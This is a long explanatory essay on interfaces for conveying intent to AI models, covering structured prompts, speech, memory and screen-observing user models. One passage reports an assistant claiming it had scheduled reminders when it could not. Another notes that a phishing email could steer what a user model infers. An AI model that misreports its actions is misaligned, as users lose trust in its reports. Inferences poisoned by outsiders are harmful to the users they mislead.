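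The tests favoured the new tools in some ways. The Textoshop study used tasks that involved as many of the tool's features as possible, and showed participants a short video of the relevant feature before each one. The DirectGPT study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which often removed a smiley face's eyes when someone asked it to remove the nose. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, so the gap in speed may be smaller now. DirectGPT also makes it unnecessary to check whether the model changed anything beyond what the user asked for, and that advantage is likely to last longer. Participants found this check hard when the chat model returned a whole text, and one called it "basically impossible".

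The same guarantee causes trouble when one change requires others elsewhere. If the team leader selects one sentence and moves the deadline from Friday to Monday, a second mention of Friday further down stays unchanged. For changes to a whole text, such as putting it in the future tense, everyone in the DirectGPT study typed an ordinary prompt. Typing is also quicker when objects are easier to describe than to select with a mouse, as with "all red circles".

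The screen also showed participants in the DirectGPT study which words to change or which picture to reproduce, so they knew exactly what they were aiming for. The tool's designers suspect pointing helps less when people are still exploring. The Textoshop results offer some support. All 12 participants preferred Textoshop for fitting fragments into a story, but four preferred the text editor and chat for exploring variations.

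Textoshop's tone picker comes close to the slider that Linus Lee wanted, which would make a letter ten per cent gentler. But gentleness is not one of the three default tones, and raising the sentiment might make the letter cheerful rather than gentle. The team leader can rename a slider "gentle", but the model then determines what a setting of seven out of ten means.

### Fields made from the request

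A system can also read the request and build controls to suit it. In *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for people who design website and app screens with AI. They analysed 907 pieces of advice and example prompts from the guides of six design services to find out what users need to specify, and sorted the contents into four levels: the product as a whole, its design system, its features, and single components such as buttons.

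The user types a request, and the system breaks it down into editable properties at these levels. It also shows how the properties are related, because changing one often affects others. After generating the screen, the system analyses the result and shows which properties it contains. The designer who asked for a "trustworthy" checkout page could then see whether the system had interpreted the word as blue colours, traditional lettering or more white space.

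In a comparative study, participants felt more in control of expressing their intent and interpreting the output, and found refinement more predictable. These findings are mostly about perceptions, and someone who feels in control can still get the wrong page. The method also gives the model two more chances to make a mistake, first when it turns the request into properties and again when it describes the finished screen. If it misinterprets "trustworthy" the same way both times, the two lists will match despite the error.

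### Prompts as objects

*AI-Instruments* (Riche, Offenwanger and colleagues, 2025) turns prompts into objects that the user can manipulate directly. Its four prototypes are containers, lenses, prompt fragments and brushes. With a brush, the user can carry an instruction from one object to the next. The team leader could keep "criticise the work, not the person" as a tool and apply it to every difficult letter.

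*OOPrompt* (Xu, Ma and Chen, 2026) applies an idea from object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of objects with named properties. The user types a request or loads a template, and the system divides it into properties such as the goal, audience and tone. The user can add, delete or rewrite properties, rank them by importance, and ask for alternative wordings. The system then sends the model a prompt in ordinary language, JSON (a data format with labelled fields), or a mixture of both. To write to a different employee next month, the team leader would change only the name and the flaw.

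Twenty people, most of them students, tried an early version on tasks such as planning a trip, and their comments shaped the final version. Eight of them came back to test it. Xu and colleagues report that it made planning and repeated rewriting faster and clearer than ordinary prompting, and that it suited ambiguous, exploratory tasks. It was less suited to forming an opinion, and the extra steps took time and interrupted the chat. The eight testers were a friendly audience because they had helped develop the design, so the drawbacks they found may be stronger evidence than the benefits.

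### Candidates arranged by their differences

To edit properties, users need some idea of what to put in them. *Luminate* (Suh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead has the model suggest possibilities. When the user enters a prompt, the model first generates dimensions along which answers could differ, then generates many answers that vary along them. The user can pick one or two dimensions and see the answers arranged along them.

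For the letter to Mara, the dimensions might be directness and warmth. The team leader might find that he likes the letters that are both direct and warm, a combination he had not thought possible. Like other sets of candidates, these letters help more with an indeterminate detail, such as how to protect her standing, than with the flaw in the report. If the model doesn't include a dimension for how private the letter is, all the candidates may be unsuitable for her colleagues to see.

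### A template with eight fields

A template goes further than these tools by fixing the fields before anyone makes a request. *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Peng, 2026) tests a template named for five questions beginning with W and three beginning with H.

| Field | What it covers | In the letter to Mara |
|---|---|---|
| What | The task | A letter asking her to rework the report |
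| Why | The purpose | The recommendation must follow from the figures |
| Who | The writer and the audience | Her team leader, writing to Mara and perhaps her colleagues |
| When | Timing | By Friday |
| Where | The setting | Office email |
| How-to-do | The method | Name the flaw, then the deadline |
| How-much | Quantities | 150 words |
| How-feel | Tone and style | Gentle |

The fields would probably have helped the team leader. The "When" field is an obvious place for the deadline that he left out because it had not changed, and "Who" might have reminded him about her colleagues.

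Peng wrote 60 tasks in Chinese, divided equally between business analysis, technical explanation and travel planning. Each task had three versions: one short sentence, all eight fields in JSON, and the same eight fields in ordinary prose. Three Chinese models answered every version, which produced 540 answers. One of the three, DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it served the user's intent, a measure Peng calls goal alignment.

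The prose version averaged 4.61, the short sentence 4.34 and the JSON 4.09. The prose fields helped most in business analysis, raising the score from 3.82 to 4.50, but in travel planning they lowered it from 4.80 to 4.53. Peng's explanation is that "analyze the online education market" could call for five sentences or 10,000 words, whereas most people who ask for a Tokyo itinerary want much the same thing. For the itinerary, the extra fields mainly add requirements that the answer may fail to meet.

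The main difficulty with these scores is that the tasks had no user and no record of what one wanted, so the judge had to infer the intent behind the short sentences. Peng acknowledges that part of the advantage may come from the extra information in the fields rather than from better communication of the same intent. DeepSeek-V3 also gave its own answers almost perfect scores. Excluding those scores widened the template's lead from 0.26 to 0.36 points, so that bias does not explain the result.

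The short sentences did better on the more conventional measures. They scored a perfect 5.00 for following constraints, but Peng points out that this score is meaningless because the prompts contained no constraints. They also led in overall quality, by 4.90 to 4.53, which the lack of constraints explains less easily. In addition, 20 users of Peng's platform recalled needing about 3.3 follow-up prompts per task before adopting the template and 1.1 afterwards. This group didn't include people who had given up on the template, who would presumably have reported less improvement.

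### The template in other languages

*Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (Peng, 2026) repeated the comparison in English and Japanese. It also added prompts in which DeepSeek-V3 expanded the short sentence into all eight fields by itself. The same three models produced 2,160 answers in total, and DeepSeek-V3 again judged them.

| Goal alignment (1–5) | Chinese | English | Japanese |
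|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentence | 4.34 | 4.49 | 4.64 |
| Eight fields in JSON | 4.09 | 2.45 | 3.39 |
| Eight fields in labelled prose | 4.61 | 4.23 | 4.44 |
| Eight fields expanded by AI | 4.49 | 4.23 | 4.39 |

The template beat the short sentence only in Chinese, where the scores in the first three rows match the earlier study's to three decimal places. These scores appear to come from the same answers, so they don't count as a second success. The most consistent result is that JSON did worse than prose. Tools that can send JSON, such as OOPrompt, may therefore get worse results when they do, though other models may handle it better.

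Peng emphasises that the fields expanded by AI scored about as well as those written by hand, and concludes that a single sentence may be enough to get the benefits of the template. But in English and Japanese, the template had no benefit over the short sentence. The expansion can also guess wrong, such as by filling in "Why" with a flaw that Mara's report doesn't have. The user could correct this by reading the fields before sending them, but nobody did so in the experiment.

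### Intent Signal Theory

Peng (2026), in *Intent Signal Theory*, places these results in a general framework. It gives each detail of an intent a weight, w, for its importance to the task, with all the weights adding up to one. A second number, m, is 1 if the prompt states the detail and 0 if it doesn't. The "encoding loss" is the share of the weighted intent that the prompt leaves out:

encoding loss = 1 − Σ w × m

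Suppose that the need for rework and the flaw each have a weight of 0.3, and that Mara's standing and the deadline each have 0.2. The team leader's original request states only the need for rework, so its encoding loss is 0.7. Adding the flaw lowers the loss to 0.4. Some of this loss may do no harm, because the model can often supply what is missing. Peng calls a detail *public* if the model can predict it from its training, and *private* if it is specific to the user.

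Peng's central claim, the Theorem of Irreversible Intent Loss, is that a model cannot recover a private detail that the prompt leaves out and can only substitute something generic. The proof uses the data processing inequality, the result in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The proof is correct but establishes little, because the theorem assumes that neither the prompt nor the model's training contains usable information about the detail. It follows almost immediately that the output won't contain any either. The theorem also excludes earlier messages, memory and documents, where a real assistant would look.

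Scoring structure and content separately is more useful. A letter that names the wrong flaw still includes a sentence about a flaw, so it gets full marks for structure but none for content on that detail. A judge who doesn't know the right flaw will think the letter is complete.

This also casts doubt on the template's earlier scores, because goal alignment is the main measure in both 5W3H experiments. In one of the supporting studies, people rated a sample of 60 answers. On answers that the model judge had given a perfect 5 for goal alignment despite missing details, the human average was 3.12. Across the sample, human and model scores for goal alignment correlated at only 0.25, compared with 0.70 for the scores that checked each detail.

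All four studies that support the theory are by Peng, who created the template and co-founded a company that develops tools for writing structured prompts. The paper discloses this and calls for independent replication. It also overstates the second study's results, claiming that the advantage of structured prompts survives translation into three languages and holds across six families of models. That study used three models and found that plain sentences did better in two of the languages. The theory's claim about private details is sound, mostly for reasons that don't depend on these experiments. It is still unclear whether the template's eight fields help people convey such details.

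### Specifications and plans

Coding agents, which write, run and change programs, make a similar idea practical for longer jobs. Before writing code, the agent writes a specification, which describes what the program must do, and a plan, which lists the parts it will change and in what order. The user edits both, and the agent works from the edited versions. The specification and plan are a form of *stored intent*, a record of what the user wants that they can inspect, edit and reuse.

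Suppose a programmer asks for a to-do app, and the AI first writes a specification in which the app saves the list in the browser. If the programmer wants to see the same list on a phone, they can correct that line in a minute, whereas correcting the finished app would take perhaps an hour. The specification also keeps the current requirements separate from the rest of the conversation, much like the consolidated list that Laban and Hayashi recommend.

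The rule for when to read a plan is much like the one for when to ask a question, except that the reader may overlook the mistake. Let p again be the chance of a misunderstanding, C the cost of acting on it, and d the chance that the user notices it in the plan. If correcting the plan takes almost no time, reading it saves time on average when

p × d × C > the time it takes to read

Suppose an agent's plan takes 5 minutes to read, and there is a 30% chance that it contains a misunderstanding that would take 60 minutes to fix later. A programmer who catches half of such misunderstandings by reading the plan saves 9 minutes of fixing on average, which is more than the reading takes. A programmer who catches only a quarter saves 4.5 minutes and would do slightly better to let the agent start. So a long plan that people skim could take more time than it saves.

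There is fairly good evidence that complete instructions help agents. But in AM-Bench and the tests by Gulati and colleagues, the researchers supplied those instructions themselves. Nobody had to find the mistakes in a draft plan, so the results don't show how much rework such a review would prevent. An agent may also miss some requirements in a long specification, as models did with the long prompts that Yang and colleagues tested.

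The closest tests of people editing an intermediate text come from design. Park and colleagues' study of screen designs found more predictable refinement, which should mean less rework, although designing a screen differs from supervising an agent for an hour. *DesignerlyLoop* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lets designers edit the model's reasoning. A diagram shows the designer's intent in one layer and the model's steps in another, and the designer can correct or regenerate a single step without starting again. In a study with 20 designers, this improved the quality and creativity of their designs.

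Wang and colleagues also warn that structured tools often fix the meaning of a design too early. A programmer who hasn't decided how the to-do app should handle overdue items may accept whatever behavior is in the specification, because the specification has to define one. It would be safer to mark the point as open and let the agent build two small versions to compare.

### What the controls leave out

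A control lets users express only what its designer or the model included. Shneiderman chose the headings of his panel, and Peng chose the eight fields. In Luminate, the model chooses the dimensions based on the same incomplete request it would otherwise use to write the letter.

Controls can partly overcome this limit by including fields for details that only the user knows. For example, a model that has learned what letters about weak reports usually contain could provide an empty field labelled "main problem with the report", which the team leader would fill in within seconds. This can work well when the kind of detail is predictable, even if its content is private.

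Controls and templates do badly with details that nobody would think to ask about. For example, the team leader may have approved the faulty recommendation himself in an earlier draft, and a fair letter would admit it. He could add this in Shneiderman's text box, Textoshop's editable labels or OOPrompt's extra properties, but he would have to think of it unprompted.

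## Speech, pointing, memory and observation

If the team leader explained the problem to a colleague in the corridor, he might well mention that he had approved the faulty recommendation himself. Talking takes little effort, so people say things they would never bother to type. They may therefore leave some information out of prompts simply because typing is slow.

### How fast people type and talk

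In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), Dhakal, Feit and colleagues had about 169,000 volunteers each copy 15 English sentences on computer keyboards. The volunteers averaged 52 words per minute, with the slowest tenth below about 26 and the fastest tenth above about 78. They came from the website of a company that offers typing courses, and 72% had taken a typing course, so people in general may type more slowly. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, Palin, Feit and colleagues measured an average of 36 words per minute among 37,370 volunteers typing on phones.

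In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (2016), Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues had 48 students enter short phrases into an iPhone, once with its keyboard and once by speaking to a speech recogniser made by the Chinese company Baidu.

| Method | Study | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Computer keyboard, English | Dhakal and colleagues | 52 |
| Phone keyboard | Palin and colleagues | 36 |
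| Phone keyboard, English | Ruan and colleagues | 52 |
| Phone keyboard, Mandarin | Ruan and colleagues | 43 |
| Speech, English | Ruan and colleagues | 153 |
| Speech, Mandarin | Ruan and colleagues | 123 |

Speech was almost three times as fast in both languages, though it left slightly more errors in the finished text (1.30% against 0.79%). Two of the researchers worked for Baidu when they planned the study. The test took place in a quiet room, and Ruan and colleagues present the results as an upper bound.

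All three studies measured copying, which leaves out the time a person needs to decide what to say. Ruan and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people dictated 13.6 words per minute when copying a text but only 7.8 when composing one. Speech recognisers were much worse then, so those speeds are out of date, but thinking presumably still slows people down. Ruan and colleagues also cite Shneiderman's argument that speaking uses some of the same mental resources as solving problems. If he is right, it is harder to plan a letter while dictating it than while typing it.

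The details missing from the request about Mara would add perhaps 40 words. At the speeds in the table, the team leader would need 46 seconds to type them on a computer and 16 seconds to say them. Saving half a minute might encourage him to include more detail. But he left out the flaw in the report because it seemed too obvious to mention, and it would seem just as obvious if he were speaking.

### Bits per second

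Words per minute measures how fast people produce words, but some words carry more information than others. Information theory measures that information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A predictable answer carries less, and so does a predictable letter, such as the "u" after a "q".

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act on information at about 10 bits per second. For example, an expert typist copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or 10 keystrokes per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, they reviewed about a century of earlier experiments and ran none of their own. Tasks involving movement, perception and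 memory had similar rates, whereas the senses take in around a billion bits per second.

If each character carries one bit, the average volunteer with a computer keyboard produced about 4 bits per second, and the students who spoke English to their phones produced about 13. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) measured the information rate of recorded English conversations directly, using a language model to estimate how surprising each word was, and also arrived at 13 bits per second.

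A better-known estimate for speech, from Coupé and colleagues (2019), is three times as high, at about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports. They found that languages spoken faster carry less information per syllable, so the rate is similar across languages. The other estimate is lower because it accounts for context. Listeners who have followed the conversation can partly predict the next word, so they learn less from hearing it.

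The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the figure of 10 bits per second holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say makes up most of the information that a person processes. Walking, for instance, requires constant small corrections that nobody decides on. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Since people state their requests deliberately, the objection hardly affects prompts.

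A second limitation matters more here. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. When someone copies a text, it counts which keys they press but not how long they hesitate first. In a conversation about Mara, the hesitation might be the most useful part.

Some misunderstandings can be resolved with very little information. The two readings of "tell Mara nicely" had probabilities of 82% and 18%, so telling the system which one is right conveys about 0.7 bits on average. At 10 bits per second, the team leader could send that in less than a tenth of a second, but first he has to notice that his words can mean two things.

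### The channel, the range and the rules

In the talk *The Prompt Is Still a Punch Card* (AI Engineer, 2026), Ted Johnson, co-founder of the meeting-assistant company JoinIn AI, separates three easily confused properties of an interface. The *channel* is the medium that carries the person's intent, such as a keyboard or microphone. *Expression* is the range of meaning the interface permits. The *protocol* is the set of rules for the exchange, including who may speak and when.

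Language models greatly widened the range of what people can enter, from a command line's fixed commands to any sentence. But people often still use a keyboard, and the exchange still follows the rules of the punch-card era, when programmers prepared a complete job, handed it to an operator and waited for the printout. A chat user likewise prepares a complete message, sends it and waits. The wait is far shorter, but the system still can't take part while the person is working out what to ask.

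When the team leader dictates a prompt, software turns his speech into text, so the model receives the same kind of finished message as if he had typed it. If the pitch of his voice showed that he was only considering whether to offer Mara a call, the transcript leaves that out.

Full-duplex voice systems, which listen while they speak, also change how conversation with a machine works. Johnson's talk includes recordings of PersonaPlex, a research model from the chip maker NVIDIA. In one, a person mentions starting a diet, and the model starts recommending vegetables. When the person interrupts to say they have signed up for a marathon, the model stops and switches to advice on long runs and recovery. In another recording, the model makes short sounds of acknowledgement while a person thinks aloud about murals, without taking over the conversation.

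This would let the system ask the team leader a question in the middle of his explanation, while the answer is still on his mind. Knowing when to speak is harder. Johnson's co-founder asked a commercial voice system about a basketball game, then pretended that Johnson had walked in and greeted him. The system replied as though the greeting were meant for it. In a demonstration of JoinIn's own assistant, a group agrees that expenses over $5,000 need a second approver, and someone later suggests $10,000 without addressing the assistant. The assistant asks whether it should update the requirement, which is probably the right response, since the remark may or may not be a decision.

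These examples show that the designs are possible, but a founder chose them for a talk, and they come with no measurements. Speech could also make one known problem worse, because a passing idea that a person could delete from a typed message stays in the conversation when they think aloud. Spoken requests are therefore likely to contain more of the rejected proposals that confused models in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

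### Pointing at things and sketching them

Some intents are hard to put into words. A sketch can show several spatial relations at once, while a sentence has to describe them one at a time. Someone who wants a chart in the top right corner of a page, level with the second paragraph, can draw a box there in a second or two. But the box doesn't show whether its exact size matters.

People can point to an object instead of naming it, with a finger in a room or a mouse on a screen. Users of DirectGPT, which supports pointing with a mouse, finished their tasks faster than in chat. Gaze can also indicate an object, and it takes no effort, but it is a much less reliable instruction because people may look at a sentence when they want to change it, when they like it, or when they are reading. A system could use gaze to guess what "this" refers to in a spoken request, but it would be unwise to act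 on a glance alone.

People most need to point when they don't know what something is called. In *Beyond Chat and Clicks*, Hao, Sun and colleagues (2026) watched nine people use two complicated programs for the first time, one for exploring data and one for training small neural networks. They recorded participants getting stuck 159 times. In 40 of those cases, the participant didn't know what something on the screen was, and in 31 they couldn't find a control they wanted. A chat assistant can answer both kinds of question, but the user has to describe the screen in the question and then match the written answer to the right button.

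Their tool, a browser extension called DOMSteer, removes most of this translation. It receives the user's typed question along with the current state of the page, and answers on the page, for example by highlighting a control or attaching an explanation to it. In a test with 12 people, it cut the time per task by 25% compared with ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in assistant. Participants completed 100% of the tasks correctly with DOMSteer and 91.7% with Atlas. The study was small and its tasks had right answers, but it suggests that a request can be short and still clear when the system also receives the page the user is looking at.

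### Instructions and memories that last

A system can also get information from outside the current request. With standing instructions, the user writes a rule once and the system applies it to every conversation. The team leader might write, "Never send anything in my name without showing me first." Standing instructions work well for rules that seldom change, and he can review and correct them later. They are less useful for details like the flaw in Mara's report, which will be irrelevant by next month. A rule can also be broader than he intended. "Keep criticism gentle" works for letters to his team, but he may not want it applied to a complaint about a supplier.

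With memory across sessions, the system decides what to keep, so the user doesn't have to write it down. *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant with three kinds of memory. The first is a short profile of the user's lasting traits, which accompanies every request. The second tracks the current session. The third holds the history of earlier sessions, arranged as a tree from general topics down to single events, and the assistant searches it only when it needs to.

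After each session, PASK compares new evidence with the profile. It strengthens traits that the evidence supports, lowers its confidence in old ones as time passes, and discards unusual traits with little support. This is meant to stop a single unusual day from changing the profile. But if the team leader was especially gentle with Mara in her first months because she was new, each gentle letter would strengthen that trait, and the system might go on softening his criticism after she had become the most experienced person on the team. Xie and colleagues illustrate the benefits of long-term memory with selected cases, but don't measure how often it causes the assistant to make mistakes.

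### Learning about people from their screens

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with a system that observes what a person does on their computer. From this it infers a general user model, or GUM, which is a collection of statements about the person in ordinary language. Other programs can then consult the model. Horvitz, one of its designers, also built LookOut.

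When the user types or clicks, the software first takes a screenshot, and a model that can read images describes what has changed. A filter then checks whether the user would expect the system to record this kind of information, and is supposed to block things like bank passwords.

Next, a language model *proposes* statements that the observation supports, writing out its reasoning before each one. For example, a wedding invitation on the screen supports "User is invited to a friend's wedding". It also suggests, with less certainty, that the user needs to buy or rent a suit.

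The model then assigns each statement a *confidence*. In this example, the invitation gets 1.0 because it is on the screen, while the suit gets 0.4. Each statement also gets a score for how quickly it will go out of date, since "is debugging a memory leak" should expire sooner than "is a doctoral student".

Finally, the system *revises*. It retrieves earlier statements that resemble the new one, favoring recent ones, and has the language model combine them. In one case, it had recorded, with a confidence of 6 out of 10, that the paper's first author looked at ice cream recipes while writing. It then inferred, also at 6, that he had sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It combined these into a broader statement, that ice cream recipes regularly distract him, and gave it the maximum confidence of 10.

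A GUM could supply information for the letter to Mara that no template covered. If the team leader had approved the earlier draft on his computer, the GUM might have recorded the approval and could remind him of it when he asked for the letter.

### How accurate the guesses are

To test the method, Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people build a GUM from their last 200 emails. Each participant judged ten of the GUM's statements, and 76% were correct, including all those with the highest confidence. Versions without retrieval, or without both retrieval and revision, were about as accurate, but participants preferred the full system's statements.

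The main measured benefit of the full system was in its confidence scores. Shaikh and colleagues measured these with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth, which is 1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 without retrieval, and they call it well calibrated. But giving every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored 0.18, so the confidence scores did little more than match the overall level of accuracy.

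In a second study, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. Accuracy was similar, at 79%, but the Brier score was 0.28. That is worse than the 0.25 the system would have scored by always answering "50%", though the difference is within the margin of error. The system was mostly too unsure of true statements. Under the ask-or-act rule, this leads to unnecessary questions, a milder fault than acting on false beliefs.

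An accurate statement isn't necessarily useful, either. One participant, after reading a statement that correctly named his employer, asked, "What's so special about this?" The GUM's practical value is clearer in Gumbo, an assistant that used it to offer help. Participants rated 25% of Gumbo's suggestions at 6 or 7 out of 7. For one participant, Gumbo worked out a moving plan from the date, the budget and a conversation with a roommate that was partly in another language. For another, who enjoyed planning trips, it offered ideas for a honeymoon without planning the trip.

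A further 21% of the suggestions were promising but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders when it could not do so. Other suggestions came after the person had already done the job. All five participants knew the researchers or knew someone who did, so they may have been more patient than average.

### When to help without being asked

An assistant that watches continuously has to decide at every moment whether to say anything. PASK treats this as a trade-off similar to the one in LookOut:

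value of speaking up = benefit of the help − λ × cost of the intrusion

The number λ sets how heavily intrusions count. The system aims for the highest total over time, so it should stay silent when the expected benefit is too small. Xie and colleagues trained a model called IntentFlow on examples to choose what to do without calculating this total during a conversation. It can stay silent, give a quick explanation, or search its memory and then decide whether to offer fuller help.

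They tested it on transcripts of 100 real sessions from work, study and daily life, in which people had marked the turns where help was needed. GPT-5.2 judged the models' responses. The table shows how often each model responded suitably when help was needed and when it wasn't.

| Model | Help needed | No help needed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentFlow | 83.1% | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.3% | 78.3% | 80.8% |
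| GPT-5 Mini | 66.5% | 88.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.9% | 93.4% | 66.2% |

The other models tended to be good either at helping or at keeping quiet. IntentFlow also held up better in long conversations. In turns 57 to 60 it averaged 81.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash had fallen to 70.8%. But IntentFlow had an advantage because some of its training data came from the same collection of sessions as the test. The comparison also included mostly small, fast models, so it doesn't show what the strongest models can do.

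Users would notice the errors even with the best result. About 58% of the 3,936 turns in the test needed no help. An error rate of 14.8% on those turns means three or four unwanted remarks in an average session of roughly 20 minutes. A student following a lecture may tolerate this, but people in a meeting about Mara's report probably wouldn't.

### Privacy and hidden guesses

A system that monitors a screen captures much that is unrelated to the user's requests. In the email study, participants flagged seven of 180 statements as violating their privacy, despite the filter meant to prevent this. One participant was surprised that the system named friends. Another found that it had inferred, with fairly high confidence, an interest from a phishing email. That error points to a security problem, because anyone who can email a user can try to change what the assistant infers about that user.

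Shaikh and colleagues recommend keeping the whole system on the user's own computer or private servers. In their studies, it ran on machines that only the research team could access. One participant said he would never have installed it if he hadn't known and trusted the researcher. Local storage protects the user from outsiders, but it does less for other people whose information appears on the user's screen. Mara's emails would appear on the team leader's screen, and she would have no say in what his assistant inferred from them.

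The inferences can also affect a result without the user knowing. Suppose the system has concluded from a few curt messages that the team leader is losing patience with Mara, and makes the letter slightly colder. He would see the cold letter but not the inference behind it. In an ordinary chat, he could at least reread his prompt and see that he hadn't asked for a colder tone.

A GUM's users can read, edit and delete its statements, which makes it a form of stored intent, but they may not always want to read them. Participants saw statements that they were unhappy with their job or struggling with their research, which they had marked as correct. One found such remarks judgemental, and another said she felt "validated". A third would have preferred to hide statements about her abilities and see only the suggestions. Hiding the statements would be more comfortable for users, but then nobody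 would correct the quarter or so that are wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to show, next to the draft, only the few inferences that influenced it, such as "I assumed you wanted to be firm with Mara".

Stale statements raise the same difficulty. The team leader can correct a belief that was never true as soon as he sees it, but he may not notice when a true one goes out of date. GUMs give statements less weight as they age, at a rate that depends on each statement's score. The paper describes a score of 1.0 as slow decay, but in its printed formula a higher score makes a statement lose weight faster, so either the description or the formula must be wrong. Even with the right formula, age is only a rough guide to whether a statement still holds, because a preference may last for years and then end the day Mara gets promoted.

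### Reading intent from the brain

Neural interfaces record brain activity instead of relying on a keyboard or voice. Their best-established use is to restore speech. By 2023, researchers had used 256 electrodes to decode the attempted speech of a participant who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. The decoder produced 62 words per minute and got 9.1% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

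For someone who can't speak, this is a remarkable improvement. The team leader would be better off with a phone, since 62 words per minute is only slightly faster than average typing, and about ten of his 40 words would come out wrong. Newer decoders may well make fewer errors, but a decoder of attempted speech still starts from words the person is trying to say. Decoding words before a person tries to say them has so far been less accurate, even with only about ten short phrases to choose from.

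More electrodes may not make people communicate much faster. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* argues that a device can record far more brain activity without a matching increase in task-relevant information, because the person still has to make each decision in turn. If the team leader hasn't decided how he wants to protect Mara's standing, no recording can reveal it.

A speculative proposal from 2026 would replace words with a model that learns to translate one person's brain activity into patterns another person's brain could use. It would start with simple sensations and words, then move on to more complex thoughts. Nobody has built such a system, and it would need about a million times the resolution of the speech decoder. Its proponent sees a substantial chance that it would fail completely and lists psychosis and a disrupted sense of identity among the risks.

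Even if it worked, the first messages would be very imprecise. In the proposal's example, one person thinks of paraxanthine and the other receives caffeine, a slightly different molecule. They would find and correct such errors by talking to each other.

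## Reading and checking what the system returns

Even if the team leader could convey his whole intent at once, he would still have to read what came back. In *How Many Words Do We Read Per Minute?* (2019), the psychologist Marc Brysbaert combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute on average. For a long report, that gives

5,000 words ÷ 238 words per minute ≈ 21 minutes

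The 150-word letter to Mara takes only 38 seconds to read. If the team leader also asks a research agent whether the company should move its warehouse and gets a 5,000-word report back, reading it at the same speed would take about 21 minutes. A model that writes 50 words per second would produce that report in under two minutes.

He may first want to find the answer, which takes seconds if the recommendation is in the first paragraph and perhaps the full 21 minutes if it is in the last. To understand the answer, he has to follow the reasons for it. A shorter report doesn't always make this easier, because a difficult point may need an example or a definition. He also has to check whether the report meets his intent. If he needs a site that night-shift workers can reach by bus and the report doesn't mention buses, he has to remember that condition himself and search the report to be sure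 it is missing.

At the rate Wen and colleagues found for GPT-5.4, about 12 of 40 citations in a report would fail to support their claims. To find them all, a reader would have to check every citation. At two minutes each, this would take 80 minutes, almost four times as long as reading the report.

### A short answer with the detail behind it

The most common remedy is to put a short answer first and let the reader ask for more. Google redesigned its assistant Gemini this way in May 2026. Jenny Blackburn, who leads its interface design, described the old answers to Fast Company as "the giant wall of text". A typical answer now begins with a simple summary, followed by short blocks of text, pictures and a few key points. Blackburn said the changes should make answers easier to scan and less tiring to read, and that in testing the new answers appeared just as quickly. She gave no figures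 for how much people understood or how many mistakes they caught.

A summary can save a lot of time. If the warehouse report has a 100-word summary and ten sections of 500 words, the team leader can read the summary and two sections in under five minutes. But he has to choose the sections by their headings, and he may skip one called "Site conditions" that explains that the cheaper site floods. A better summary would include any fact that could reverse the recommendation, but the system has to know which facts would do that for him. The summary may also change the meaning of what it shortens.

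A newer way to save time is to start the answer before the model has finished working on it. OpenAI says that its GPT-6 Instant model starts answering questions that need a web search 44% sooner on average than the previous version. As Tom's Guide points out in *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers*, this measures when the answer starts, not when it is complete. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI gives GPT-6 an Intelligent UI to dial up chatbot's interactive outputs*, the model builds its answer in parts, each based on what it has found so far, and OpenAI trains it to keep the whole answer consistent. Someone who reads only the first part may still miss a later correction.

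### Highlighting, labels and comparisons

Highlighting changes only how the text looks. For example, a system could print the sentences it judges most important in the warehouse report in black and the rest in grey. A reader who distrusts the selection can still read the grey text, which is an advantage over a summary. But the report is as long as before, and if the system underrates the flood risk, the team leader is less likely to notice it in grey than in ordinary print.

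Highlighting probably works best for showing what has changed. Participants in the DirectGPT study struggled to check this in chat. A program can compare the old and new drafts word by word and mark every difference, without judging which differences matter. The team leader could then skip the unmarked sentences in the second draft of his message to Mara, provided he had read the first.

Labels can also show what a passage is for. Zhao, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Attributed Long-Form Question Answering with Intent Awareness*, had models label their own reports as they wrote them. A label before each paragraph gives the paragraph's function, such as defining a term or comparing two findings, with a short reason. A label at each citation gives the reason for citing the source, such as that the sentence uses the source's method. In a user study, the labels made reports more readable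 and helped direct people's attention, especially when the subject was unfamiliar.

Writing the labels also changed the reports. On a benchmark of scientific questions, Claude Opus 4's score for backing up its claims with citations rose from 79.6 to 86.0 out of 100. Its score for including the points a good answer should contain rose only from 84.3 to 85.5, and the other two large models showed no improvement on that measure. Labels therefore seem more useful for checking what a report contains than for adding what is missing. They don't always improve citations. On a second benchmark, the precision of o3's citations, meaning how well the sources supported the claims, fell from 39.1 to 27.2.

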